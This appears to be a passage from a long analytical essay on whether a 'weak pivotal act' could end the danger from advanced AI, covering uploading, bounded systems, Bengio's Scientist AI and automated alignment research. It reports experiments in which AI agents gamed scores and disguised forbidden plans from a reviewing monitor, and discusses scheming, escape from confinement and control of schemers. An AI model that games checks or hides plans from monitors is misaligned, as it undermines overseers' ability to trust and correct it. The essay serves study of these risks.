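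In *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* (2024), Michael Soareverix proposes software that spreads widely and disables GPUs. He compares it to Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, and notes that such software could not create worse weapons. It looks safer than the other two candidates but is not sufficient, because owners would repair or replace their chips, protect the new ones and go back to building AI. A modest version might not even need an AI, since people wrote Stuxnet without one. To disable every chip for years, the software's creator would have to keep defeating the world's security experts, and an AI that could do that would not be passively safe.

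The software fails as Yudkowsky would predict, because making it sufficient to end the danger would make its creator dangerous. But three forum posts are a small sample, and none came from a team that had spent months on the problem.

### How much a failed search proves

Yudkowsky says that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, and "not for want of people looking for them". A reader of point 7 objected that it is hard to prove a negative. That is true, but a failed search can still be evidence. The evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find a weak pivotal act had one existed.

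Suppose that before the search there was a 30% chance that a weak pivotal act exists. Out of 100 possible worlds, 30 would then have such an act. A search with a 50% chance of finding the act if it exists would succeed in 15 worlds and fail in 85. The act exists in 15 of those 85 worlds, so after a failed search the chance that it exists is about 18%. A search with only a 10% chance of finding it would fail in 97 worlds, and the act would exist in 27 of them, or about 28%.

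In general, if *p* is the chance that the act exists before the search and *q* is the chance that the search would find it if it did, the chance after a failed search is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

A failed search would lower the probability that a weak pivotal act exists from 30% to 1% only if the search had about a 98% chance of finding such an act if there was one. "There are no pivotal weak acts" sounds like a claim that the probability is 1% or lower.

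The public part of the search was small. The *Pivotal Acts* page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, lists 13 posts from 2021 to 2025, including an unrelated question about a pre-order in Russia. Only three are older than *AGI Ruin*, and two of those are debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The first debate has 261 points from readers, while the bacteria proposal has nine and the GPU software proposal has two. The page leaves out Arbital and MIRI's private work, so the full search was certainly larger, but nobody has published an account of it.

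Some of Yudkowsky's supporters doubt that many people have looked for a weak pivotal act. One complained that effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities most concerned about AI risk, had mostly avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years. A commenter explained that the subject seemed likely to give bad people ideas, and that others who were better at mathematics and alignment were presumably considering it in private. If enough people reasoned this way, very few would have looked for such an act.

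Secrecy weakens the evidence further. One writer who went through all of *AGI Ruin* said he would not publish an idea for a pivotal act that he thought would work, so he saw the lack of public examples as weak evidence. Suppose that searchers had a 50% chance of finding an act and a 20% chance of revealing it if they did. The chance of a public example would then be 10%, and the lack of one would leave the estimate at about 28%.

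Failed searches are also weaker evidence if the searchers think alike. If a weak pivotal act exists and ten people each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. If they all fail, an initial 30% probability that such an act exists falls to 13%. But if they have read the same essays and overlook the same possibilities, ten people may be little more likely to find it than one. Christiano makes a related complaint about alignment research as a whole, saying that society has spent very little effort on it and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI's failure to find a weak pivotal act is not strong evidence that none exists.

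The search could be done better. One reader suggested a document listing the 20 most common proposals with their strengths and weaknesses. The same reader also suggested a confidential contest for ideas too dangerous to publish. A panel of trusted experts would release the harmless entries and take the promising ones to people who could pursue them.

For now, anyone as confident as Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists has to rely mainly on the arguments from opposition and training. If someone already put the chance that one exists at 5% because of those arguments, a failed search that had a 50% chance of finding an existing one would lower that figure only to about 3%.

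### Willing rivals

The argument from opposition assumes that rivals will resist, but some might not. A laboratory may be racing only because others are, and might be relieved if everyone stopped. One commenter thought that people should try hundreds of different requests, compromises and bargains with influential people before concluding that nanobots are the answer.

Another commenter replied that persuading a few leaders would not be enough. Companies and governments in several countries would have to agree, and anyone could found a new company. Cheating would be tempting and hard to detect, and nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous. A ban on making GPUs might be easier to check, but many more people would oppose it.

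In Yudkowsky's argument, one determined holdout is enough for the danger to continue. Still, the number of rivals who want to keep building advanced AI affects how powerful the AI used to stop them has to be. If most companies and governments want to stop, they have far more money, staff and legal authority than the few who don't. But such a coalition might be able to end the danger without AI. To count as a weak pivotal act, a proposal would have to use AI to supply something the coalition lacked, such as a reliable way to catch cheaters.

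### Harmless systems that outperform people

A defender of point 7 argued that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. This is wrong as stated, because chess programs play better than any group of people. He also said that anyone who can name a pivotal act does not need an AI to perform it, but people can name conjectures that nobody can prove. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on either claim, since in his own story of the aliens a harmless machine finds a proof that mathematicians could not.

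He needs a narrower claim, that AI can't be both harmless and better than people at the work that would end the danger. Chess and theorem-proving are closed subjects with clear rules for success. Stopping every dangerous AI project means dealing with the open world and with people who resist, and an AI skilled at that may well be dangerous. This claim is plausible, but he assumes that the AI has to do the whole job. One commenter hoped for an AI that could design nanotechnology better than people can but would be no better than them at hacking or deception, and thought that skill might be enough for a pivotal act.

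## The case for a narrow system with one large task

In his argument from opposition, Yudkowsky assumes that an AI must outwit people who resist. Some pivotal acts might depend instead on a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, and working out how to build it wouldn't require outwitting anyone. An AI that supplied the technology would have to be brilliant at one kind of engineering, but it could be hopeless at hacking, persuasion and strategy, because people would decide what to build and how to use it. Without those skills, the AI would struggle to take over the world.

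In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave a reason to think that people could build such a system. He argued that evolution did very little to fit human brains for science and much more to fit them for gaining power over others, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but added that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how good at science they can make an AI without also making it good at taking over the world.

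Yudkowsky also placed his hopes in a narrow use of AI. If humanity survived, he hoped it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer "nanosystems", machines built molecule by molecule. He expected the first workable alignment method to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. But he called even this engineering "lethally dangerous", and preferred it only because having the AI write AI code or model human psychology in detail would be worse.

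### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The most developed example is the one in which Arbital imagines a behaviorist genie, barred from modelling minds in detail, uploading fifty researchers as fast computer programs. The whole plan would run roughly like this:

1. The operators let the genie study matter and machines but not people.
2. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible.
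3. The genie finds a design without simulating whole human brains as test cases, and builds the device with molecular nanotechnology.
4. The operators scan fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.
5. The researchers solve alignment and check their work at leisure.
6. Somebody uses the solution to end the danger.

In one calendar month, each researcher would live through 10,000 months, or about 830 years. Together, the fifty would do more than 41,000 years of work. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, there would be between three months and two years in which only a few groups had AGI. If alignment takes a good team fifty years, the uploads would finish it in less than two days.

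They could run much more slowly and still finish in time. At 200 times real time, they would get fifty years in three months. If building the equipment took all but the last month, they would need to run at 600 times real time. So the system that designs the hardware may not need to be as capable as the example suggests.

The uploads' speed would help them less with experiments. A test that takes an ordinary computer one hour would feel to them like more than a year, unless they also had much faster computers. They would do best on problems they could solve by thinking alone, and nobody knows how much of alignment can be solved that way.

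The plan is attractive mainly because its general intelligence comes from human beings. The narrow system doesn't have to reason about rivals, politics or what people value, since the uploads can do that, and nobody has to align the uploads as they would an alien mind. But fifty people who spend centuries together inside a computer might still quarrel, despair or change their minds about their purpose, and nobody outside could follow their work as it happened.

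Solving alignment would not stop a careless laboratory from ignoring the solution, so step 6 matters as much as the others. One supporter of uploading wanted the researchers to build a fully aligned superintelligence, which would then protect the world. Another commenter suggested running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers to track AI projects everywhere and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Either way, the uploads or whoever controlled their computers would become the most powerful group on Earth. The plan therefore requires trusting these people instead of an AI, which is probably easier but not trivial.

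### What the genie would have to know

This machine's purpose is to run minds, so a ban on modelling minds gets in the way of building it, more for some parts of the job than for others.

| Part of the job | What the genie must know | Effect of the ban on modelling minds |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tools | Chemistry, materials and molecular machinery | Little or none |
| Scanning a brain | Anatomy, and how to record fine structure without losing it | Small, if the genie treats the brain as tissue |
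| Turning the scan into a program | How nerve cells behave and which details a simulation can leave out | Serious, because a detail matters only if it affects thought |
| Testing the program | What a faithful copy would do | Severe, because the obvious test is to run a person |
| Building fast computers | Electronics, power and cooling | Little or none |
| Understanding the order | What the operators mean by "error" | Some, because it must model their intentions a little |

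Arbital allows a possible exception to the last of these. The genie might model its programmers' intentions better than it models other people, though not well enough to manipulate them.

Testing is harder to arrange. One way to enforce the ban on simulating people is a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. It would have to reject every computation that is a person and still pass enough harmless ones for the genie to do its work. A test that cautious would probably also reject a simulation of a large piece of human brain, which is what an engineer would want to examine. If the test were loosened to allow this, the genie might create and delete thousands of people while it looked for errors.

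A forum commenter suggested a way around this. The AI would build a system for uploading many kinds of living tissue, starting with non-brain tissue or very small brains. The system would then move on, without the AI, to increasingly complex animals and finally to people. This division of labour is sensible because ordinary scientists could compare each simulated animal with the real one. But it would take time, and Yudkowsky's window may be only a few months long.

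Another way to keep a narrow system safe is to withhold facts from it. A comment in the forum thread *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggests hiding so much about the physical world and human biology that the system could not model the world well enough to take over. It also suggests using only answers that people can test. This approach might suit a system that designs computer chips, but one that designs brain scanners needs detailed knowledge of human biology.

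Neuroscience is a long way from the goal. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a working simulation requires more than a wiring diagram. The genie would have to do most of the remaining work, and one commenter doubted that an AI could do neuroscience well enough without being fairly general.

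Nanotechnology raises a similar doubt. Defenders point out that living cells are already working molecular machines, so better ones should be possible. But a critic argued that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how to build them from published papers, because too many different accounts of the nanoscale would fit the same weak data. The critic said it would need new experiments and a lot of labour, probably done by robots. A genie with a laboratory full of robots has many more ways to affect the world than one that only writes designs.

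The scans could also be dangerous. Arbital lists a complete, very detailed scan of a human brain as a possible existential catastrophe, because researchers might use it to work out the brain's algorithms and quickly build an unaligned AI that used them. The operators would have to keep the scans secret while using them to prevent a catastrophe from unaligned AI.

The most common objection to uploading is that dangerous AI may arrive before the uploads do. Running fifty uploaded people at 10,000 times normal speed takes as much computing as running 500,000 at normal speed, and whoever has that much could probably run an AI beyond human level. One reply was that a second limited AI could design a factory for ultra-fast computers, which would give the project hardware that nobody else had. This helps only if the project is far ahead of its rivals, and it adds another very capable system to make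 safe.

Arbital claims only that the ban on modelling minds might make the genie significantly easier to build safely, not that the genie would be weak. The forum post *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is more pessimistic. It says that if an AI can do science and engineering well enough for a pivotal act and does not value human survival for its own sake, there is no obvious way to keep it from adopting dangerous strategies. If that is right, the ban removes some routes to disaster but leaves the genie able to build things that could kill everyone.

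### The operators must supply the plan

A narrow system can't advise its operators on how to use it. One critic of pivotal acts argued that a narrow superintelligence is not enough without an outline of the perfect act, because people would have to work out the details themselves, and these are likely to be horribly complicated. For example, an AI limited to molecular engineering could design a machine to destroy computer chips, but it could not predict which governments would retaliate or how owners would disguise their chips.

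Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much people could make up for the limits of AI systems. Ngo expected people to do whatever the systems couldn't at each stage. Yudkowsky expected that, before AGI, people would use AI for "marginally new things that depend on doing one thing humans can't do". He thought wholly new things would require more general systems, because they depend on many different abilities beyond the human level.

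How much this matters depends on the act. For uploading, people already have the outline, and they understand most of the parts the genie would leave to them, such as choosing the researchers, guarding the building and deciding when to stop the simulation. For an act that has to defeat hostile groups all over the world, making the plan may be the hardest part. A narrow system is therefore best suited to an act that people can already describe and would carry out themselves if they had one more technology.

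### Making people more intelligent

Greater human intelligence is also something people can describe but can't yet produce. Arbital counts it as a potential pivotal act if the best enhanced people would be significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people alive now. An expensive method that added the equivalent of five IQ points, and didn't work reliably on people who are already very smart, would not count. Gene therapy that raised everyone to the equivalent of at least 120 IQ is a borderline case. It would help billions of people but produce nobody more able than today's best researchers.

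Enhancement would work much like uploading. Someone would find a way to make a group of people much more intelligent, and those people would solve the problems that had defeated everyone else. The advantage over uploading is that they would remain ordinary citizens with bodies, families and legal rights, but they would think at roughly normal speed and so get only one year of work done per calendar year.

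Some enhancement needs no advanced AI. By 2025, American companies were selling predictions of embryos' intelligence to help parents choose which one to implant. The gain is limited because parents can choose only among the embryos they have, and the children then have to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 who finished a doctorate at 25 would do so in the early 2050s. Even a prodigy who began serious research at 18 would not start until the mid-2040s. If Yudkowsky is right that the leading groups will have at most two years, any method that starts with embryos would come too late unless something else stops AI development first.

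A treatment for adults could work much sooner, but nobody has one that makes healthy adults dramatically more intelligent. A narrow AI might help by searching for changes to genes or brain tissue that improve thinking, which doctors could then test on volunteers. A ban on modelling minds would restrict this system more than the uploading genie in one respect, because improving a brain requires predicting how each change will affect a person's thinking and character, while copying one faithfully doesn't require knowing why it works. Human trials could replace some of these predictions, but they would take years.

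Different methods of enhancement therefore have trouble meeting different conditions for a weak pivotal act. Embryo selection doesn't need AI and would be too slow. A powerful treatment for adults might need AI, but designing the treatment could take a system that understands human minds very well. With either method, the enhanced researchers would still have to deal with everyone who was building AI in the meantime.

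Some supporters of enhancement have drawn the same conclusion. The commenter who described uploads building an aligned superintelligence wrote in the same comment that he did not think alignment was tractable enough for humanity to try to save itself with aligned AI. He now wants international agreements to end the immediate danger by stopping dangerous AI, and he wants humanity to use the time to enhance people until some future generation is better able to handle the problem.

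### Bounded systems for chosen subjects

The other proposals would give companies something safer to build instead of using one system for a single dramatic task. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, supposes that people can neither slow AI down much nor learn to align arbitrarily strong systems in time. It then considers whether they could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from systems that are extremely good at some things and deliberately poor at others.

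The post treats each ability as a dimension in a large space. Systems above one boundary can deliver a significant part of superintelligence's benefits, and systems above another can cause catastrophes that nobody can interrupt. A bounded AI is above the first boundary and below the second, in what the post calls the "Goldilocks Zone". The proposal depends on the conjecture that this zone exists. For each system, builders would assess how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them in time, both inside its chosen subject and outside it. The system counts as bounded if these assessments are enough to show that using it won't cause unacceptable damage.

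One of the post's examples is an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It must understand the scientific literature, design chemical searches and run tests on cells or miniature organs, but it must not understand human psychology well enough to persuade people, or computers well enough to copy itself out of the laboratory. A trustworthy person, or a program that doesn't use AI, approves every experiment in advance. The builders also bias its search towards drugs that resemble ones already tested.

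Boundaries can also be placed around the AI instead of inside it. The post discusses a half-serious idea for training a scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A less capable system would translate only its answers about medicine into English. The scientist AI couldn't easily manipulate its operators, and if it escaped, any new Sumerian on the internet would be suspicious.

These precautions make sense for medicines but fit pivotal acts badly. A search biased towards familiar drugs is safer because it avoids radically new ones, while a pivotal technology has to be radically new. The post also says that builders must understand a subject well before they can bound a system in it, so it rules out fully automating alignment research. Brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology seem to fail the same test.

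Another argument for bounded systems is that if they turned out to be nearly as profitable as general ones, the race to AGI might lose its appeal. A commenter objected that a world reasonable enough to stop there wouldn't be rushing ahead in the first place. The commenter added that persuading the leading laboratories wouldn't be enough, because many other groups would soon be able to build unaligned systems and one of them would. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available and widely used, and that it might be possible, though not easy, to change this.

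This reply has some merit, since it's easier to give up a dangerous product when a safe one does nearly the same job. But the commenter's objection is old. Arbital had already rejected building only harmless theorem-provers, arguing that humanity can't coordinate well enough to choose one kind of AI indefinitely. A commenter there added that if a safe AI cost ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work, it would take very good coordination to keep people from using the unsafe one. Bounded systems could reduce the coordination needed, but the post starts from the premise that attempts to slow AI down will fail. Its plan still needs nearly everyone to refrain from building the strongest systems.

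Of these candidates, bounded AI comes closest to one that its supporters call weak. The commenter who objected that other groups would build unaligned systems had also suggested aiming the work at a pivotal act. The same reply agreed with "something in this direction" and described the systems as not powerful enough to need full corrigibility, but it didn't name an act that such a system could perform.

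### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, would leave an AI's knowledge unrestricted and remove its goals. His Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (a system's means of acting on the world). It proposes limiting the last two and raising intelligence as far as possible.

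Companies train today's assistants to please their users. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this teaches a system to care about the consequences of what it says, which can lead it to acquire goals that nobody intended. The Predictor's builders train it only to model the world accurately, never to act or hold a conversation. Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the Predictor may withhold what it knows but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. He also argues that predictors with hidden goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

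LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design. The argument is roughly that a Predictor could do coordinated harm only by giving misleading answers that fit together across many questions. Such patterns are rare before training starts, training doesn't directly reward them, and the rules that make the Predictor accurate also penalize them.

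LawZero wants to use the system to speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents and help people understand the risks of AI. These uses are valuable, but none is a pivotal act as it stands. For example, a predictor that oversees one company's agents does nothing about a company that refuses to install it. The design also isn't weak, since its supporters want understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope". They expect it to be safe mainly because it has no goals, whereas a passively safe system would be safe whatever its goals were.

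People who wanted a pivotal act from the Predictor would have to supply their own plan or search for one. Suppose they wrote a program that generated a billion designs for a brain scanner and asked the Predictor how likely each was to work. Suppose ten of the designs would work, and the Predictor mistakenly gave top scores to one in a million of the rest. The program would find the ten good designs and about a thousand bad ones with equally high scores, so a design picked from the top of the list would have about a 1% chance of working. The search would have found the Predictor's mistakes even though the Predictor had not lied or schemed, and some of the bad designs might be dangerous as well as useless.

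Together, the search program and the Predictor would also form a system that picks actions for their consequences, which the Predictor was designed to avoid. LawZero's researchers accept that people could build the Predictor into an agent, and their guarantees cover only goals that arise within the Predictor itself. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that Bengio hasn't thought through what would follow if he succeeded, and that his system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. This matters most when people act on the AI's predictions. If a trusted Predictor announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail, so an accurate forecast would have to account for the Predictor's own influence.

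## The case for having limited AI do alignment research

An uploading machine would help with alignment only indirectly, by giving human researchers more time. Many people in the field would rather have AI do the alignment research. They hope that an AI about as able as a good human researcher will still be too weak to take over the world, while thousands of copies could figure out how to align a somewhat stronger model. That model would help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

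### From a "minimal viable product" to superalignment

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, used his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. He borrowed the term from business, where it means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. His version would be an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, and that people might not need to find one themselves if they could build a system that would.

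Machines work faster than people and can try more ideas in parallel, so a laboratory short of talented researchers could make progress by using more computing power. A language model might produce a million ideas, and people would only have to pick out the good ones. Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, it is easier to evaluate work than to produce it. He also thought the system could stay quite limited, because it wouldn't need access to the open internet or have to reveal everything it had learned, as long as its output was sometimes useful.

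OpenAI took up the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power. The plan's collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether the approach works, though it suggests that a company may put far fewer resources into alignment than it promised.

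### Carlsmith's version

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the most careful current defence. He uses "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP. But people might be able to build an alignment MVP and still need its help to build an aligned superintelligence.

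Carlsmith doesn't expect all alignment research to be equally easy to automate. He sorts it by how people judge the results:

- Some research improves a number, such as the rate at which a model lies on a standard test.
- Some resembles ordinary science. Researchers interpret experiments, make predictions and test them.
- Some is conceptual, such as working out what a safety argument for a superintelligence would have to show. People can only think about it and argue, as they do in philosophy.

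He is fairly optimistic about automating work that people can test by experiment, and he would use the resulting AI researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He also thinks people could keep supervising the research, so an alignment MVP need not mean handing everything over to machines.

### What each step has to achieve

For the plan to count as a weak pivotal act, it has to meet the four conditions in point 7 along the way:

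1. Builders make an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best people. It has to be *passively safe*.
2. They run thousands of copies. The whole group has to be passively safe as well.
3. The copies find a way to align a stronger model, and people establish that it works. The AI is *needed* only if people could not have found the method in time themselves.
4. The stronger model helps to align its successor, for as many rounds as it takes. Each model has to be either too weak to cause a catastrophe or really aligned.
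5. Somebody uses the finished method, or a superintelligence built with it, to keep others from building an unaligned AI. Without this, the act is not *sufficient*.

The plan does well on the need for AI. What it lacks is expert thinking, which an AI could supply.

Running many copies of an AI adds risk, and a safety test on one copy is poor evidence of how safely ten thousand would work together. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

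A bigger difficulty is that each model has to help align its successor. After a few rounds the models are no longer weak, and everyone's safety depends on how well the previous model did this work. If each round has a 5% chance of an alignment failure that nobody notices, the chance that ten rounds all go right is only about 60%. Leike and Carlsmith can accept some of this risk, since neither promised that every system in the chain would be passively safe. But the chain would count as a weak pivotal act in the strict sense only if the early, weak models finished all the research that the safety of later models depends on.

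### Agents with a score to improve

The best evidence that AI can do some of this research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

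For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

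The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the shares, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

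The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, about 40% for hallucination and power seeking, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had not been optimizing for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the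 best one is probably partly due to luck.

Anthropic's public summary reports a larger difference between agents and people on deception, with agents closing 85% of the gap and people 20%. A chart in the paper favours the agents even more, because it compares their average *best* idea on deception with the *average* human idea.

In a smaller experiment, the most relevant one for the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 against 156 on an index of general ability). Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. So a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one, using only about 2,400 training examples. But the difference in ability was tiny, the early version had already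 had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same audit that was used for the final result.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated with 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The check on general abilities was less reassuring. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by as much as 12 points, and the check could reliably detect only falls larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

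### Agents without a score

The same model did badly when it had to decide for itself what good research would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, chips for experiments and full web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

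The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Leike was right in this case that judging research is easier than producing it, but the criticism didn't enable the agents to write better papers.

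Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures were probably not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work people hand to agents, not how many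 researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this is the hardest part for agents. Such an intern is well short of Carlsmith's alignment MVP, which has to do every part of the job.

### Why alignment research is hard to grade

Leike's proposal depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research. One reader of his essay objected that training an AI to produce strategies that look promising to reviewers also trains it to produce strategies that fool them. Similarly, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people's own understanding of alignment limits what they can get from an AI, because customers who don't understand a problem have trouble telling which expert to hire and whether the work is good.

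Leike replied that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with an AI's help, they won't be able to recognise one that a person wrote either, so human research would be stuck too. This reply would be strong if human and AI researchers made the same mistakes in the same ways.

They probably don't, according to Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper assumes that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals, and argues that the plan could still end with people deploying a misaligned AI that they believe to be safe. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, it might write a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test",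 which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. AIs can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

Their hardest problem is how to add up the evidence. Suppose people start out thinking a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. AI researchers then produce ten papers, each reporting a result three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and people should still think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 20. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would miss this problem, since each might be sound on its own.

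Other sciences recover from mistakes like this. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905, and nobody died because of the delay. Alignment researchers, however, might discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous system.

Carlsmith replies that the graders only have to judge work at the level of the best human researchers, not the work of a superintelligence. He adds that companies will spend heavily on the same problem in biology and other sciences. Researchers could also test their grading methods on questions with known answers. For example, they might keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach those results. Or they could plant subtle errors in philosophical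 arguments and see who finds them.

These experiments are useful, but it isn't clear how far their results would carry over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that success on a practice task is good evidence about the real task only if the two are closely related, which is hard to establish when nobody can grade the real one. Even ordinary AI papers are difficult to grade. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

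Much therefore depends on how much conceptual research the plan needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mainly by doing more of the kinds of experiments they already do, but he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need conceptual work too. Chen and colleagues' experiments succeeded only where a test already existed, and nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

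### Whether a good enough researcher is already dangerous

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human-level AI would not solve alignment, since human researchers haven't managed it. They think that solving it would take an AI that surpassed the greatest human geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until alignment was solved. Alignment research also requires thinking about deception, human values and how to build minds, which are among the subjects Yudkowsky would most like to keep a limited AI away from.

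The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Few people have worked on alignment, and not for long. Ten thousand copies working at human speed for one year would do 10,000 years of research. That might be enough if the problem is large but made up of steps that a good researcher could take. The objection still holds if the problem needs an insight beyond any human researcher, because extra copies won't help much with that.

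But ten thousand excellent researchers who never sleep would be formidable whatever they worked on. If they can find flaws in AI systems, they can probably find flaws in the software that confines them, so being weak probably wouldn't be enough to make them safe.

Carlsmith mostly relies on a different kind of safety. He thinks the first AI systems able to do this research might not scheme, because they could work on short, limited tasks without having long-term goals of their own. A system that studies another model's inner workings may not need to know much about its own situation. He notes that the opposite view, that any AI able to do serious science will scheme by default, implies strong predictions about what science people will be able to do with AI that doesn't scheme. The cheating that Chen and colleagues caught was mostly an attempt to get a better score, which doesn't look like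 a plan to gain power. But their agents were not doing research at the level of top experts across the whole field, so these predictions have not yet been seriously tested.

If the AIs doing the research scheme, Carlsmith would try to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, he considers using schemers for work that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking every other way they could do harm. He calls this scary and says people heading towards it should first look for another plan.

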